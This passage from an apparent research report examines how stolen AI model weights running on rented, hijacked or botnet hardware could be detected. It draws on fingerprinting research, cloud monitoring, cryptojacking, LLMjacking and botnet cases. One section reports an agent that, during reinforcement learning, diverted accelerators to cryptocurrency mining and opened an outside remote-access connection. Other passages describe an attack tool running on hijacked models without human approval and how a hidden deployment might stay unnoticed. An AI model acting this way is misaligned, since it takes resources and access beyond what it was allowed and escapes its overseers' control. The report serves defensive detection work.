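In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the power and temperature of GPUs to recover details of a model's architecture, such as its layers and its attention heads, which relate tokens to one another. In *PAGE404* (2026), a program that shared a machine with a GPU application identified the application with nearly 94% accuracy. The researchers also tried to recognise specific language models, using 80 recordings of each from one site and testing on 20 from another.

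A match of this kind requires earlier recordings of the same model. Researchers can easily make them for open-weight models, but only the developer could make them for a closed model, and sharing them with providers might reveal something about the model's design. Models with different weights can also share an architecture, so a customer's retrained version of K3 should look almost exactly like the original.

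The model's outputs identify it more specifically. Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a score for every token it could write next. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) shows that these scores lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. The model's parameters determine the ellipse, so it works as a signature that is hard to forge. A provider would need the customer's cooperation to check it, because the provider sees only encrypted traffic and most services return finished text without the scores. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses small numerical differences between types of hardware to identify components of a deployed system. The paper also describes practical defences against the technique, so a provider couldn't count on it.

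Identifying a model is much easier with access to its weights. A developer could look for a watermark of the kind Brown and colleagues tested, or compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a match is close to proof that the model is the same. But changing a single number in a file changes its hash, and customers routinely convert models into other formats, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that the models are different.

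*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the network cables would calculate the hashes, and an auditor could later ask the operator for the original data behind any of them and check it at a secure facility. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undisclosed work. It might also help a developer determine whether weights had left its own data centre, which OpenAI's published records of the July incident do not settle. But it needs special equipment and an operator that keeps the original data, so it suits a few large AI data centres better than thousands of rental machines.

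| Evidence | What it could establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature and timing | The architecture, or a likely match with a known model | The machine's readings, plus earlier recordings |
| Scores for possible next tokens | Which model produced them | The model's numerical outputs |
| Watermark | Which copy of the weights leaked | The weights and the developer's help |
| File hash | That two files are identical | The file, or a hash from someone who has it |
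| Signed statement from protected hardware | That a named model is running | The customer's cooperation and secure chips |

In the last row, a provider could ask customers to prove that they were running permitted models, rather than search for stolen ones itself. A chip with a trusted execution environment can sign a statement about the software and weights it has loaded without revealing them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this to confirm that the model an inspector tests is the one in use. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, also sees promise in the approach but doubts whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

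If a customer claims to be running an open-weight model, the provider could use a simpler check. With the customer's consent, it could send test questions to the deployed model and compare the answers with those from its own copy. Retraining would complicate the comparison because it legitimately changes a model's answers. If a customer refused every kind of check, the provider would at least have a reason to look further.

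### Why rare events produce false alarms

Suppose a cloud provider runs a million jobs, ten of which use stolen models. A test that detected all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the other jobs would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

This happens because the base rate, the share of jobs that are actually unlicensed, is so low. The formula is:

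share of alarms that are correct = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

The next table applies it to several error rates, assuming that ten jobs are unlicensed and the test finds all of them. The second row uses Rahman and Tajdari's error rate for detecting training, because nobody has published one for detecting stolen models.

| Jobs tested | False-positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
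|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.06% | 30,600 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Laboratory results can hide this problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 97% of the time when it labelled something as training, but about 62% of their runs were training. If training made up only 1% of the work and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the windows flagged as training would actually be training.

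Continuous monitoring produces more alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, so the real figure could be much lower or several times higher.

A large provider could afford to have staff check every alarm. At half an hour each, 10,000 alarms would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. Resolving the alarms would be harder, because without access to the customer's data, staff could see that a job was running a large model but not whose model it was. Many of the 10,000 cases would stay unresolved, and cutting off those customers as a precaution would harm many innocent ones.

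Providers can reduce false alarms by testing fewer jobs. The last row of the table shows a case where only 1,000 of the million jobs, including the ten unlicensed ones, have the hardware, memory and running time that a frontier model needs. The same 1% test is useful in that case. A second test would also help if it made different mistakes from the first. Raising the threshold for an alarm also reduces false alarms, but the test then misses more real cases.

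A developer's report of a theft would help more than any of these. A provider that knew roughly when the weights were stolen and how large they were could search its records for customers who received a file of that size soon afterwards and then kept suitable chips busy. The search would identify only a handful of customers, and the provider could much more easily justify asking them for proof of what they were running.

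### Providers as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks do in the enforcement of rules on money laundering. They give providers four roles:

- securing the machines, which also helps to prevent the theft of models
- keeping records of who used how much computing power
- verifying who customers are and what general type of work they do
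- enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off access

To verify workloads, the provider would first list which of its hardware could handle frontier work. It would collect examples of known jobs on that hardware and use them to build a classifier. Large customers would then pass identity checks and declare what they intended to run. The provider would compare the declarations with its readings and investigate cases where they didn't match or where the classifier's result was uncertain.

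In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for providers to keep records and cut off accounts, because they already do both. They considered large-scale training and inference likely to be recognisable, but warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. Providers could not then act against a particular model, as opposed to a customer, without seeing the customer's code or data, and later research on power supplies and chip readings has not changed that.

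The proposal was also designed for training runs far larger than the deployments considered here. Heim and colleagues used as their example a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, that required developers to report training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Eight B300s, which can do about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, would need almost 160 years at full speed to reach that total. A rack of 72 GB300s would need nearly 18 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 46 days. A rule of this kind could therefore catch an attempt to rival a leading laboratory, but it would not cover any smaller deployment.

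Lower thresholds would subject many ordinary businesses to monitoring, causing more false alarms and loss of privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to governments only with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also expect some customers to move to countries with weaker rules unless governments coordinate.

When the provider and the AI company are the same firm or close partners, neither would have much reason to report the other, and Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny. If a model is misusing its developer's own machines, there may be no independent provider.

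### Work split among several providers

A customer might hide the full extent of a project by dividing it among accounts or providers. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect it when the customer is training a model.

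The method first marks any job that might be training, based on its total computation, its speed and the capacity of the links between its machines. It then adds up each customer's marked jobs. Jobs count together if they run one after another, since each could continue where the last one stopped, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed passes a threshold, someone inspects the customer.

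Splitting a training run doesn't reduce the work it needs, and adding other activity to disguise it can only raise total usage. The separate parts also have to exchange training updates, which creates large, regular data transfers. Seferis and Fist accept some false alarms because they expect very few customers to be capable of frontier training.

Rahman and Tajdari's argument is convincing if, as they assume, fewer than ten providers are capable of the work, identity checks are reliable, and there is an arrangement for sharing records among providers or with a regulator. Such an arrangement exists only in part. They add that the method depends on each provider recognising the work on its own machines, so disguised jobs would weaken it.

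The argument mostly fails for a stolen model. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the separate parts exchange almost no data. This would be unusual in training but is normal in inference, where each copy of a model can work alone. One eight-chip machine is enough for a copy of K3, and far more than ten companies rent out such machines. Sarı's price index alone covers 75 cloud providers.

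The thresholds would not help much either. Seferis and Fist would limit speed so that a frontier model took at least three years to train. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that limit is about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 400 GB300s, which is far more than a single machine or a full rack has.

Providers that shared records could still connect the copies in other ways. They might find that the same person or company controls several accounts, or that several new customers each received a file of the same unusual size within a few days. Matching file sizes would be a good lead if the model were closed and its developer had reported the theft, though they would be constant with a popular open-weight model. The providers would need to have agreed beforehand to compare their records.

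## How are cryptojacking and stolen AI access found, and how fast?

The best evidence on how people notice unauthorised heavy computing comes from cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission. A mining program resembles a stolen model in that it uses the hardware heavily, earns more the longer it runs and leaves somebody else with the bill. Cloud providers, security companies and courts have documented many cryptojacking cases and, since 2024, cases in which criminals used other people's AI services.

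### How a cryptojacking case runs

Miners repeat a calculation an enormous number of times and earn currency for the occasional correct result. A single computer would almost never find one, so miners usually join a pool, a service that divides the work and the rewards among its members. Cryptojackers mostly mine Monero, because its payments are hard to trace and ordinary processors can mine it.

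An attack on a cloud customer often starts with a stolen password or key, or with a flaw in software that the customer hasn't updated. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 44.5% of break-ins on its platform in the second half of 2025 to software flaws, and 27.2% to weak or missing credentials. Once inside, the attacker checks how many machines the account is allowed to start, starts them and installs mining software.

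Attackers can start mining very quickly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a campaign in which an attacker with stolen credentials had miners running within 10 minutes of getting access. Sysdig (2024), a cloud security company, reports that another group used one compromised account to start more than 500 mining machines every 20 seconds. Google saw attackers install miners about 48 hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw in React Server Components, a widely used piece of web software.

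### What gives miners away

Several signs can expose a miner, and each has gaps:

- An unexpected bill shows that somebody has started new machines. It may arrive weeks later unless the customer has set a spending alert.
- Processors that never rest are unusual, because most servers have quiet hours. An attacker can weaken this sign only by mining less.
- Connections to a mining pool stand out because many pools have known addresses, which a firewall can flag. Some miners connect through an intermediate server, and a list of pools would miss those.
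- New machines may appear in a region that the customer never uses. Staff who check only their usual regions won't see them until the bill comes.
- The cloud provider may send an alert, because it can compare thousands of customers.

The last of these exposed the campaign that AWS describes. AWS engineers saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts and realised that the cases were connected. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first detection to 2 November 2025. A single customer could have noticed the miners in its own account, but not the wider campaign.

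### What victims lose and criminals earn

Cryptojacking usually costs victims far more than it earns the attackers. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, traced about 40 Monero coins, worth $8,100, to ten wallets used by a group called TeamTNT. Lang's team at Sysdig tested many kinds of AWS machine and found that mining one coin cost about $11,000. By that estimate, mining TeamTNT's coins cost the victims about $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the group earned.

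Lang suspects that TeamTNT had other wallets. Finding them would raise the group's income and the estimated cost to victims in the same proportion, so the ratio of cost to income would not change. The ratio would halve if the price of Monero doubled. It would also be lower if some of the victims' servers were already running with spare capacity, since mining on those adds little to a bill.

A court case gives a much lower ratio, about $3.50 of computing for each dollar mined. From January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III used more than $3.5 million of computing from two large cloud providers without paying, and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency with it. He opened many accounts under different names and companies, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York).

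The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances, but Parks deflected the questions. Parks told one provider that the machines were for an online training company that would teach 10,000 students at once. An earlier release from the same office, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), adds that the providers agreed to defer billing. The authorities arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the mining ended, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced Parks to a year and a day.

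This case may be the most relevant to a stolen model on rented machines, because Parks was a customer and didn't need to break in. At $5 an hour each, $3.5 million would rent about 120 accelerators for eight months, more than the 72 in a full GB300 rack. A new customer who wanted that many scarce AI chips on credit would probably face harder questions today. Even so, the case shows that a provider can see suspicious usage, ask about it and still accept a false answer for months.

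### A model that mined during training

In one case the miner was an AI agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes training a model called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The agent could run code on servers in Alibaba's cloud.

Early one morning, the cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a badly configured network. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

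The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with times when the agent was running code. The agent had diverted accelerators to mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. None of its tasks called for either, and the researchers consider both side effects of the training.

Their account gives no duration, number of accelerators or sum of money, so it is little help in estimating how long such activity could last. The researchers write that they first noticed the mining through security monitoring and not through their training curves, although it took computing power away from training. In the OpenAI incident, too, none of the alerts came from accelerator use.

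Mining also made this agent easier to catch. If it had used the same accelerators to run a second copy of a model, it would have had no reason to contact a mining pool. The firewall might still have flagged its attempts to reach internal systems, but an agent that made no such attempts could have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Stolen access to AI models

In LLMjacking, criminals use a model through a stolen key or password, so they do not need to find accelerators. The victim's charges can rise much faster than they would from cryptomining, because the AI provider already has the hardware running and one key can give access to a lot of it.

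In 2024, Sysdig reported a case that cost the victim $30,000 in three hours. It estimated that an attack nobody stopped could cost more than $100,000 a day with the most expensive models of that time. By 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated incidents in which some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and some organisations' total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. These findings come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), as quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

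At launch prices, an agent's requests to Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $0.90 per million tokens on average. At that rate, $100,000 buys about 111 billion tokens, roughly what a rack of 72 GB300s running K3 can process in a day. A stolen account can therefore supply as much work as a full rack, at least for a short time. The number of tokens the money buys varies a lot with the model and with how much of each request comes from the cache.

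#### How victims find out

The bill is the obvious sign of stolen AI access, but cloud billing data often lags several hours behind use, so a fast attack could be over before a cost alert goes out. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that one attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Shivam (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

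The activation of a new service can give an earlier warning. In several of Mandiant's incidents, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had never used. A company with no AI projects can treat any such activation as an emergency and expect almost no false alarms. A company that already uses the service heavily doesn't get this warning and has to distinguish the stolen use from ordinary growth.

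Mandiant also recommends spending caps, which limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft. At $10,000 an hour, the rate in Sysdig's 2024 case, a cap of $1,000 a day would stop an attacker after six minutes. The cap would also cut off the company's own use for the rest of the day, which may be why some companies set high limits or none.

A rough guess from the Mandiant figures is that victims took ten days to react, because charges of $100,000 a day reach $1 million in that time. The spending probably varied from day to day, and the two figures may come from different victims, so the worst cases could have lasted a few days or several weeks. Even several weeks is much shorter than the eight months for which Parks used the two providers' machines, probably because victims lost so much more each day.

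#### The market for stolen access

Many people who steal access don't use it themselves. *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (Juma, 2026) describes services called LLM mixers, which pool stolen keys and resell access to models. Customers send requests to one address, and the service forwards them using whichever stolen keys still work, so customers may not notice when a victim revokes a key.

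One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. It would have needed to sell around 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. Its income isn't public but was probably a small fraction of the victim's loss, as with TeamTNT. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that the buyers include people whom AI companies have banned and people in countries under sanctions.

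Anyone selling access to a stolen model could hardly compete with these prices, because the mixers pay nothing for their computing. An operator who rents eight B300s at $5 an hour each would need almost 500 subscribers at $60 a month to cover the rent, but the machine can serve only about seven coding agents at full speed.

Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. If they do, defenders will gather more evidence about stolen AI access and less about programs running on hijacked hardware.

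#### Decoys

Security researchers can find attacks without waiting for victims to notice, by setting up decoys called honeypots and recording who accesses them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so honeypots avoid most of the false alarms that make monitoring real customers difficult.

When researchers at Entro Labs posted working AWS keys on public websites, attackers began examining them after 17 minutes on average, and nine at the fastest (GBHackers, 2025). Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Techzine (2026) describes a supply chain behind these attacks, in which three connected groups found exposed AI servers, checked that they worked and sold access.

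In the summer of 2026, the operators of an automated attack tool mistook a Symantec decoy for an unprotected AI model and sent it the tool's complete instructions. The tool relies on hijacked models to plan and direct its attacks (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). The instructions were to look for new targets, steal credentials and install miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

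This is fairly close to a harness that keeps running on other people's models. If an owner closes one server, the tool can switch to another. It would lose its abilities only if every available model went offline or was too weak for the job.

Symantec logged more than 127,000 requests during the monitoring period. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings, and some may have come from other researchers. The total is a measure of how much searching goes on, not of how many attacks succeed. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so nobody knows how well the tool works. On 12 June 2026, however, Sysdig observed another attacker using an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool.

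### 175,000 exposed model servers

Attackers find so many models open to the internet because owners leave them that way, often by mistake. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from the same machine by default. Changing one setting opens it to the internet without password protection.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The total overstates how many an attacker could use at any moment, because 36% of the servers appeared only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

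Those 23,000 servers average about 240 observations each. If the scan recorded each server roughly once a day, they were reachable on most of the 293 days. Some owners may have opened their servers on purpose, but many probably went months without realising that strangers could use them. An exposed server at home generates no usage bill that would alert its owner. A graphics card that draws an extra 300 watts around the clock adds about 70 cents a day to the electricity bill at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

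Few of these servers could run a frontier model. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the servers, and 72% of the models used four-bit formats. At four bits, a 14-billion-parameter model takes 7 GB, while K3's files take 1,560 GB. The scan measured the loaded models, not the hardware, so it can't rule out a few powerful servers. About a third of the servers were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies, which have such hardware.

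The exposed servers are more useful to someone who needs many small models than to someone with stolen frontier weights. Small models might be enough for spam and simple fraud. Almost half of the servers also reported that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other programs, which would let an intruder do more than generate text.

A server can be found and still be difficult to get closed. A large cloud provider can contact the customer or disconnect the machine, but for a home computer, there may be nobody with both the authority and the information to act. SentinelLABS could not establish the network type of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

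### How well does the comparison hold?

A stolen model running on hijacked accelerators would show some signs of cryptojacking and some of stolen AI access, but it would lack the sign most useful for detecting each.

| Sign | Cryptojacking | Stolen AI access | Stolen model on hijacked accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | Grow with the number of machines started | Can exceed $100,000 a day | About $1,800 a day for eight B300s rented on demand; no new rental charge if the victim owns them |
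| Known addresses | Mining pools | The AI provider | None needed |
| Victims needed | Usually many | One large account may be enough | One suitable machine may be enough |
| Effect on the owner | Slow machines | Requests refused once the account reaches its limit | Accelerators missing; jobs that no longer fit in memory |

#### Why miners have to spread

To earn $29,000, the monthly rent for eight B300s at $5 an hour each, a mining group with TeamTNT's ratio of earnings to victims' costs would have to run up about $1.5 million in costs for its victims. No ordinary company would overlook that, so the group has to divide the costs among hundreds or thousands of victims. Lang reports that one of TeamTNT's campaigns allegedly reached more than 10,000 devices and services.

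Each additional victim gives somebody another chance to notice and gives security companies another sample to compare. Comparing samples is how AWS recognised the campaign it reported and how Lang found TeamTNT's wallets. An operator who runs a single copy of K3 needs only one machine with eight suitable accelerators, so there may be no second case to compare it with. If detection depends mainly on seeing the same pattern in many places, a small deployment of a stolen model is harder to find than a mining campaign.

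#### Why owners miss accelerators

However, an operator can't use just any machine, because most servers have no accelerator. Servers with eight recent accelerators are expensive and usually in demand, so their owners have good reason to keep track of them.

A large model also disrupts other work on the same hardware more than a miner does. A miner can use half a processor, or stop when the owner is active. K3 takes up more than 200 GB of memory on every chip while it is loaded, even when idle. Someone else's job would run out of memory and fail, and the person who started it would probably ask why. The operator could unload the model to make room, but would then have to read 1.56 TB back from storage before using it again.

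How soon this happens depends on how busy the accelerators are. A deployment using eight accelerators would take half of a company's 16 but less than 1% of a university cluster's 1,000, where an administrator might mistake the missing chips for a broken machine or a forgotten job. The operator would have the best chance of going unnoticed where accelerators are plentiful, poorly managed and often idle.

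#### Renting in the victim's name

An intruder with cloud credentials might instead start new accelerators at the victim's expense, as criminals already do. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports that the attackers in the AWS campaign launched groups of machines with many GPUs. Mandiant also lists renting GPU hardware among the ways LLMjackers make money.

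Eight B300s at the median on-demand price of $9.32 an hour each cost $1,789 a day, about one fifty-sixth of Mandiant's worst daily figure. That bill would shock a small firm, but it would add only about 1% to the bill of a company that spends $5 million a month on cloud computing, which could pass for normal variation. A full rack at $5 per chip-hour costs $8,640 a day and would be much harder to miss.

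The scarcity of accelerators gives some protection. Cloud providers limit how many a customer can start, and a customer who has never used any may have to request a higher limit. Even then, the chips may not be available. A miner can use whatever chips are in stock, but K3 needs a particular amount of memory and fast links between the chips.

#### Someone may find the model and not recognise it

Intruders on AI systems are often ordinary cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who broke into a server running Kestra, a program for automating work, and installed the mining program XMRig. An owner who sees unexplained load on an accelerator therefore has good reason to suspect mining.

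That assumption could hide a more serious case. Many owners would simply delete the unknown program and change their passwords. If the program was a copy of a stolen model, they would have deleted the best evidence of the theft. The Alibaba researchers reached the right explanation only because the alerts kept returning and they had detailed records of what their agent had done. An owner who finds more than a terabyte of unfamiliar files should save a copy before wiping the machine, or at least calculate the files' hashes so that a developer could compare them with those of its own model files.

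### What the known cases leave out

Most of the published times describe how fast attackers work. Far fewer describe how long it takes anyone to notice.

| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked cloud keys: from posting to first examination | 17 minutes on average | GBHackers |
| Stolen AWS credentials: from access to running miners | Within 10 minutes | AWS |
| React flaw: from disclosure to miners | About 48 hours | Google Cloud |
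| Parks: use of the providers' machines | About eight months | U.S. Attorney's Office |
| Spies collecting source code | At least 18 months | Google Cloud |
| Spies collecting nearly a terabyte of data | More than two years | Google Cloud |

The last two rows don't involve mining, but may be a better guide to a patient operator. Miners and resellers earn money from the first hour, so they can tolerate losing a victim quickly. Spies want to stay, so they avoid disturbing the owner. The group in the last row, which Google links to Iran, took almost two-thirds as much data as K3's files contain. But it didn't need to keep accelerators busy, so someone running a model would probably find it harder to stay hidden that long.

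These durations all come from discovered cases. Suppose 100 unauthorised deployments start on the same day. Owners find 40 after about ten days, and the other 60 are still running a year later. A study of the known cases would report a typical dwell time of about ten days, although most deployments had lasted at least a year.

The mix of reported cases also depends on who collects them. ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* (2023) cites a September 2022 Google report in which 65% of compromised cloud accounts had been used for mining. In Mandiant's cloud investigations from the second half of 2025, 73% of attackers were after data and only 5% of cases involved hijacked resources, with fraudulent websites and text messages given as examples. Mining may have declined, but companies also have little reason to hire expert investigators for a miner that their own staff can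 delete. Security companies tend to publicise the most expensive cases.

Two independent methods of detection can give a rough idea of how many cases both miss. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = cases found by method A × cases found by method B ÷ cases found by both

If owners discover 60 cases through provider alerts and 40 through bills, with 20 cases in both groups, the estimated total is 120. Owners know of 80 of these, so about 40 are missing. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, which is doubtful here. Both are more likely to catch large, noisy attacks than small, quiet ones, so the true number of missed cases is probably higher.

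Deliberate tests would give better evidence than the record of real crimes, because they would also count the cases where detection failed. The owner of a large cluster could start an authorised copy of K3 under an unfamiliar account, without telling the security staff, and measure how long they took to find it. The test would have to run for weeks on accelerators that cost thousands of dollars a week, but a cloud provider or AI developer could easily afford that.

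## How are botnets found, and how long do they last?

The largest botnets contain millions of infected devices, and most owners never notice the infection. Scattered machines are one place a stolen model might run, and botnets are the best available guide to how long unauthorised software can survive on them.

An infected device, or bot, regularly checks for instructions, usually by contacting a command-and-control server. Operators use bots to flood websites with traffic in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, fake ad views, steal cryptocurrency, and act as residential proxies. A residential proxy relays traffic through a device in someone's home so that it appears to come from that household, which helps criminals get past fraud checks.

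### Finding botnets through the harm they do

Many investigations start with a victim. A company under a DDoS attack can record the addresses the traffic comes from. Cloudflare, which protects more than 20% of the web, blocked 18.2 million network-level DDoS attacks in the third quarter of 2026. It gives other networks a free feed of the addresses involved so they can deal with the attacking devices.

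A fraud case led investigators to 911 S5, a proxy service that ran on hijacked Windows computers. Criminals in Ghana and the United States had used its IP addresses and stolen credit cards to place about 2,525 orders at an online shop for US military personnel, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*.

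Advertising fraud also leaves patterns. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) describes a botnet that requested about 40 billion advertisements a day at its peak. The security company HUMAN found that a few cheap models of TV box directed nearly all their requests to one family of apps, whereas ordinary television devices use a wide mix.

A botnet that only ran a model would not carry out DDoS attacks, fraud or fake advertising, so defenders would need ways to find it that don't depend on those harms.

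### Finding a quiet botnet

Internet providers can record which addresses exchange data, how much and when, without reading the content. Thousands of homes contacting the same obscure server at regular intervals would stand out. Providers can also examine domain lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Some malware generates a new list of meaningless names every day and tries them until one responds, so a TV box that looks up hundreds of unregistered names is probably infected.

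Honeypots, which are decoy devices, catch botnets that spread over the internet because the bots eventually try to infect them. They don't help when devices are infected before they are sold. Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, reports that the company Videostrong planted a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in Android boxes and sold criminals the use of them.

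Researchers who obtain an infected device can take its software apart to find the servers it contacts, though this can be slow. HUMAN Security's *BADBOX 2.0 Ups the Sophistication with a New Reverse Engineering Challenge* (2025) describes an earlier version of the TV-box botnet, part of which was encrypted with an altered form of an uncommon cipher. The analyst had to write a new decryption program to read that part.

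Investigators can also pose as customers. FBI agents bought a large number of proxies from the RSocks service in 2017 and identified about 325,000 infected devices, according to SiliconANGLE's *International law enforcement operation takes down Russian botnet* (2022). This requires no attack, but it works only if the operator sells access, which someone who kept a botnet to run a model would have no reason to do.

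#### Sinkholes

Once defenders know where bots go for instructions, they can often take over that address. The bots then report to a sinkhole, a server that the defenders control, according to the security news site The Record. The operator loses contact with the devices, and the defenders can count them. Taking over the address can be as simple as registering a domain name that the operators have let expire, which is how Pedro Falé, a researcher at the security firm Bitsight, saw inside a TV-box fraud network, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

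Sality, a botnet that spread by attaching itself to program files, was harder to sinkhole because it had no central server. Its bots passed instructions to one another, and every 40 minutes each one checked whether the machines on its contact list were still online. But the bots accepted any machine that answered correctly, including one run by defenders. The security company CrowdStrike used this weakness to remove the real machines from the bots' lists and insert its own sinkholes, as *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains. The operator could not fix the weakness because Sality had no way to update the software on infected machines.

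Sinkholes, domain lookups and malware analysis can expose a botnet that has never attacked anyone. But defenders need a first clue, such as a suspicious domain name or a copy of the malware, and in many of these cases it came from an attack or a fraud. Antivirus software is not a reliable source of such clues. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that University of Sherbrooke researchers found two free programs that enrolled computers in 911 S5, and that most antivirus companies did not know of either. Zorz reports that antivirus products also recognised almost none of BADBOX 3.0's newer components.

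BADBOX 2.0 is an encouraging exception. HUMAN had kept tracking the group behind the first version through an oddity in its network traffic, and found the group while it was still rebuilding. A quiet botnet would probably go undetected for longer than a noisy one, but it could still be found.

### How large are they?

Published sizes for the same botnet can differ by a factor of ten or more. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, puts Sality at 11 million devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* attributes the 11 million figure to Europol, but as a count of internet addresses, and puts the peak at just over one million machines. Home connections often change address, so one computer can account for many addresses over two decades. By the time of the takedown, Sality had shrunk to about 15,000 machines.

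The gap is even wider for 911 S5. The Justice Department links it to more than 19 million IP addresses, but the Sherbrooke researchers found only about 120,000 computers for rent in 2022. The lower figure is the better guide to what a customer could use at one time.

Other estimates vary because each observer sees a different part of the network. HUMAN counted over a million BADBOX 2.0 devices in March 2025, while Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reported more than 10 million four months later. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, could only narrow the size of a botnet called Aisuru to between one and four million devices.

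### Five cases

The table compares five botnets or families of botnets.

| Botnet | Devices | Active | How defenders found it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | Over 1 million at its peak; about 15,000 at the end | 2003 to August 2026 | Researchers first observed it in 2003; it infected program files | The operator lost control, but existing malware stays until owners remove it |
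| 911 S5 | 19 million addresses; about 120,000 computers for rent in 2022 | 2014 to July 2022 | A fraud investigation | It returned under a new name; police seized both versions in May 2024 |
| BADBOX | 74,000 in the first version; 1 million to over 10 million in the second | Three versions, 2023 to 2026 | Advertising fraud, network traffic and malware analysis | It returned twice |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | Over 3 million together | Aisuru by autumn 2025; all four until March 2026 | DDoS attacks and research into how Kimwolf spread | New variants appeared |
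| NetNut, also called Popa | At least 2 million | Start unclear; until July 2026 | Three security firms traced its software | Google warned that it could recover by reselling competitors' networks |

The figures for the group of botnets in the fourth row come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The largest attacks by these botnets reached about 30 terabits per second.

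NetNut was a commercial proxy service owned by Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company. Before the seizure, Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). The FBI and Google acted on the view that many device owners had not knowingly agreed to share their connections.

Like the known cryptojacking cases, these examples include only what someone found. The Dutch cyber security centre describes a botnet of at least 17 million devices that it learned of through a single researcher's report (NCSC, 2026). Without that report, the botnet might have lasted much longer.

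### Why removal takes so long

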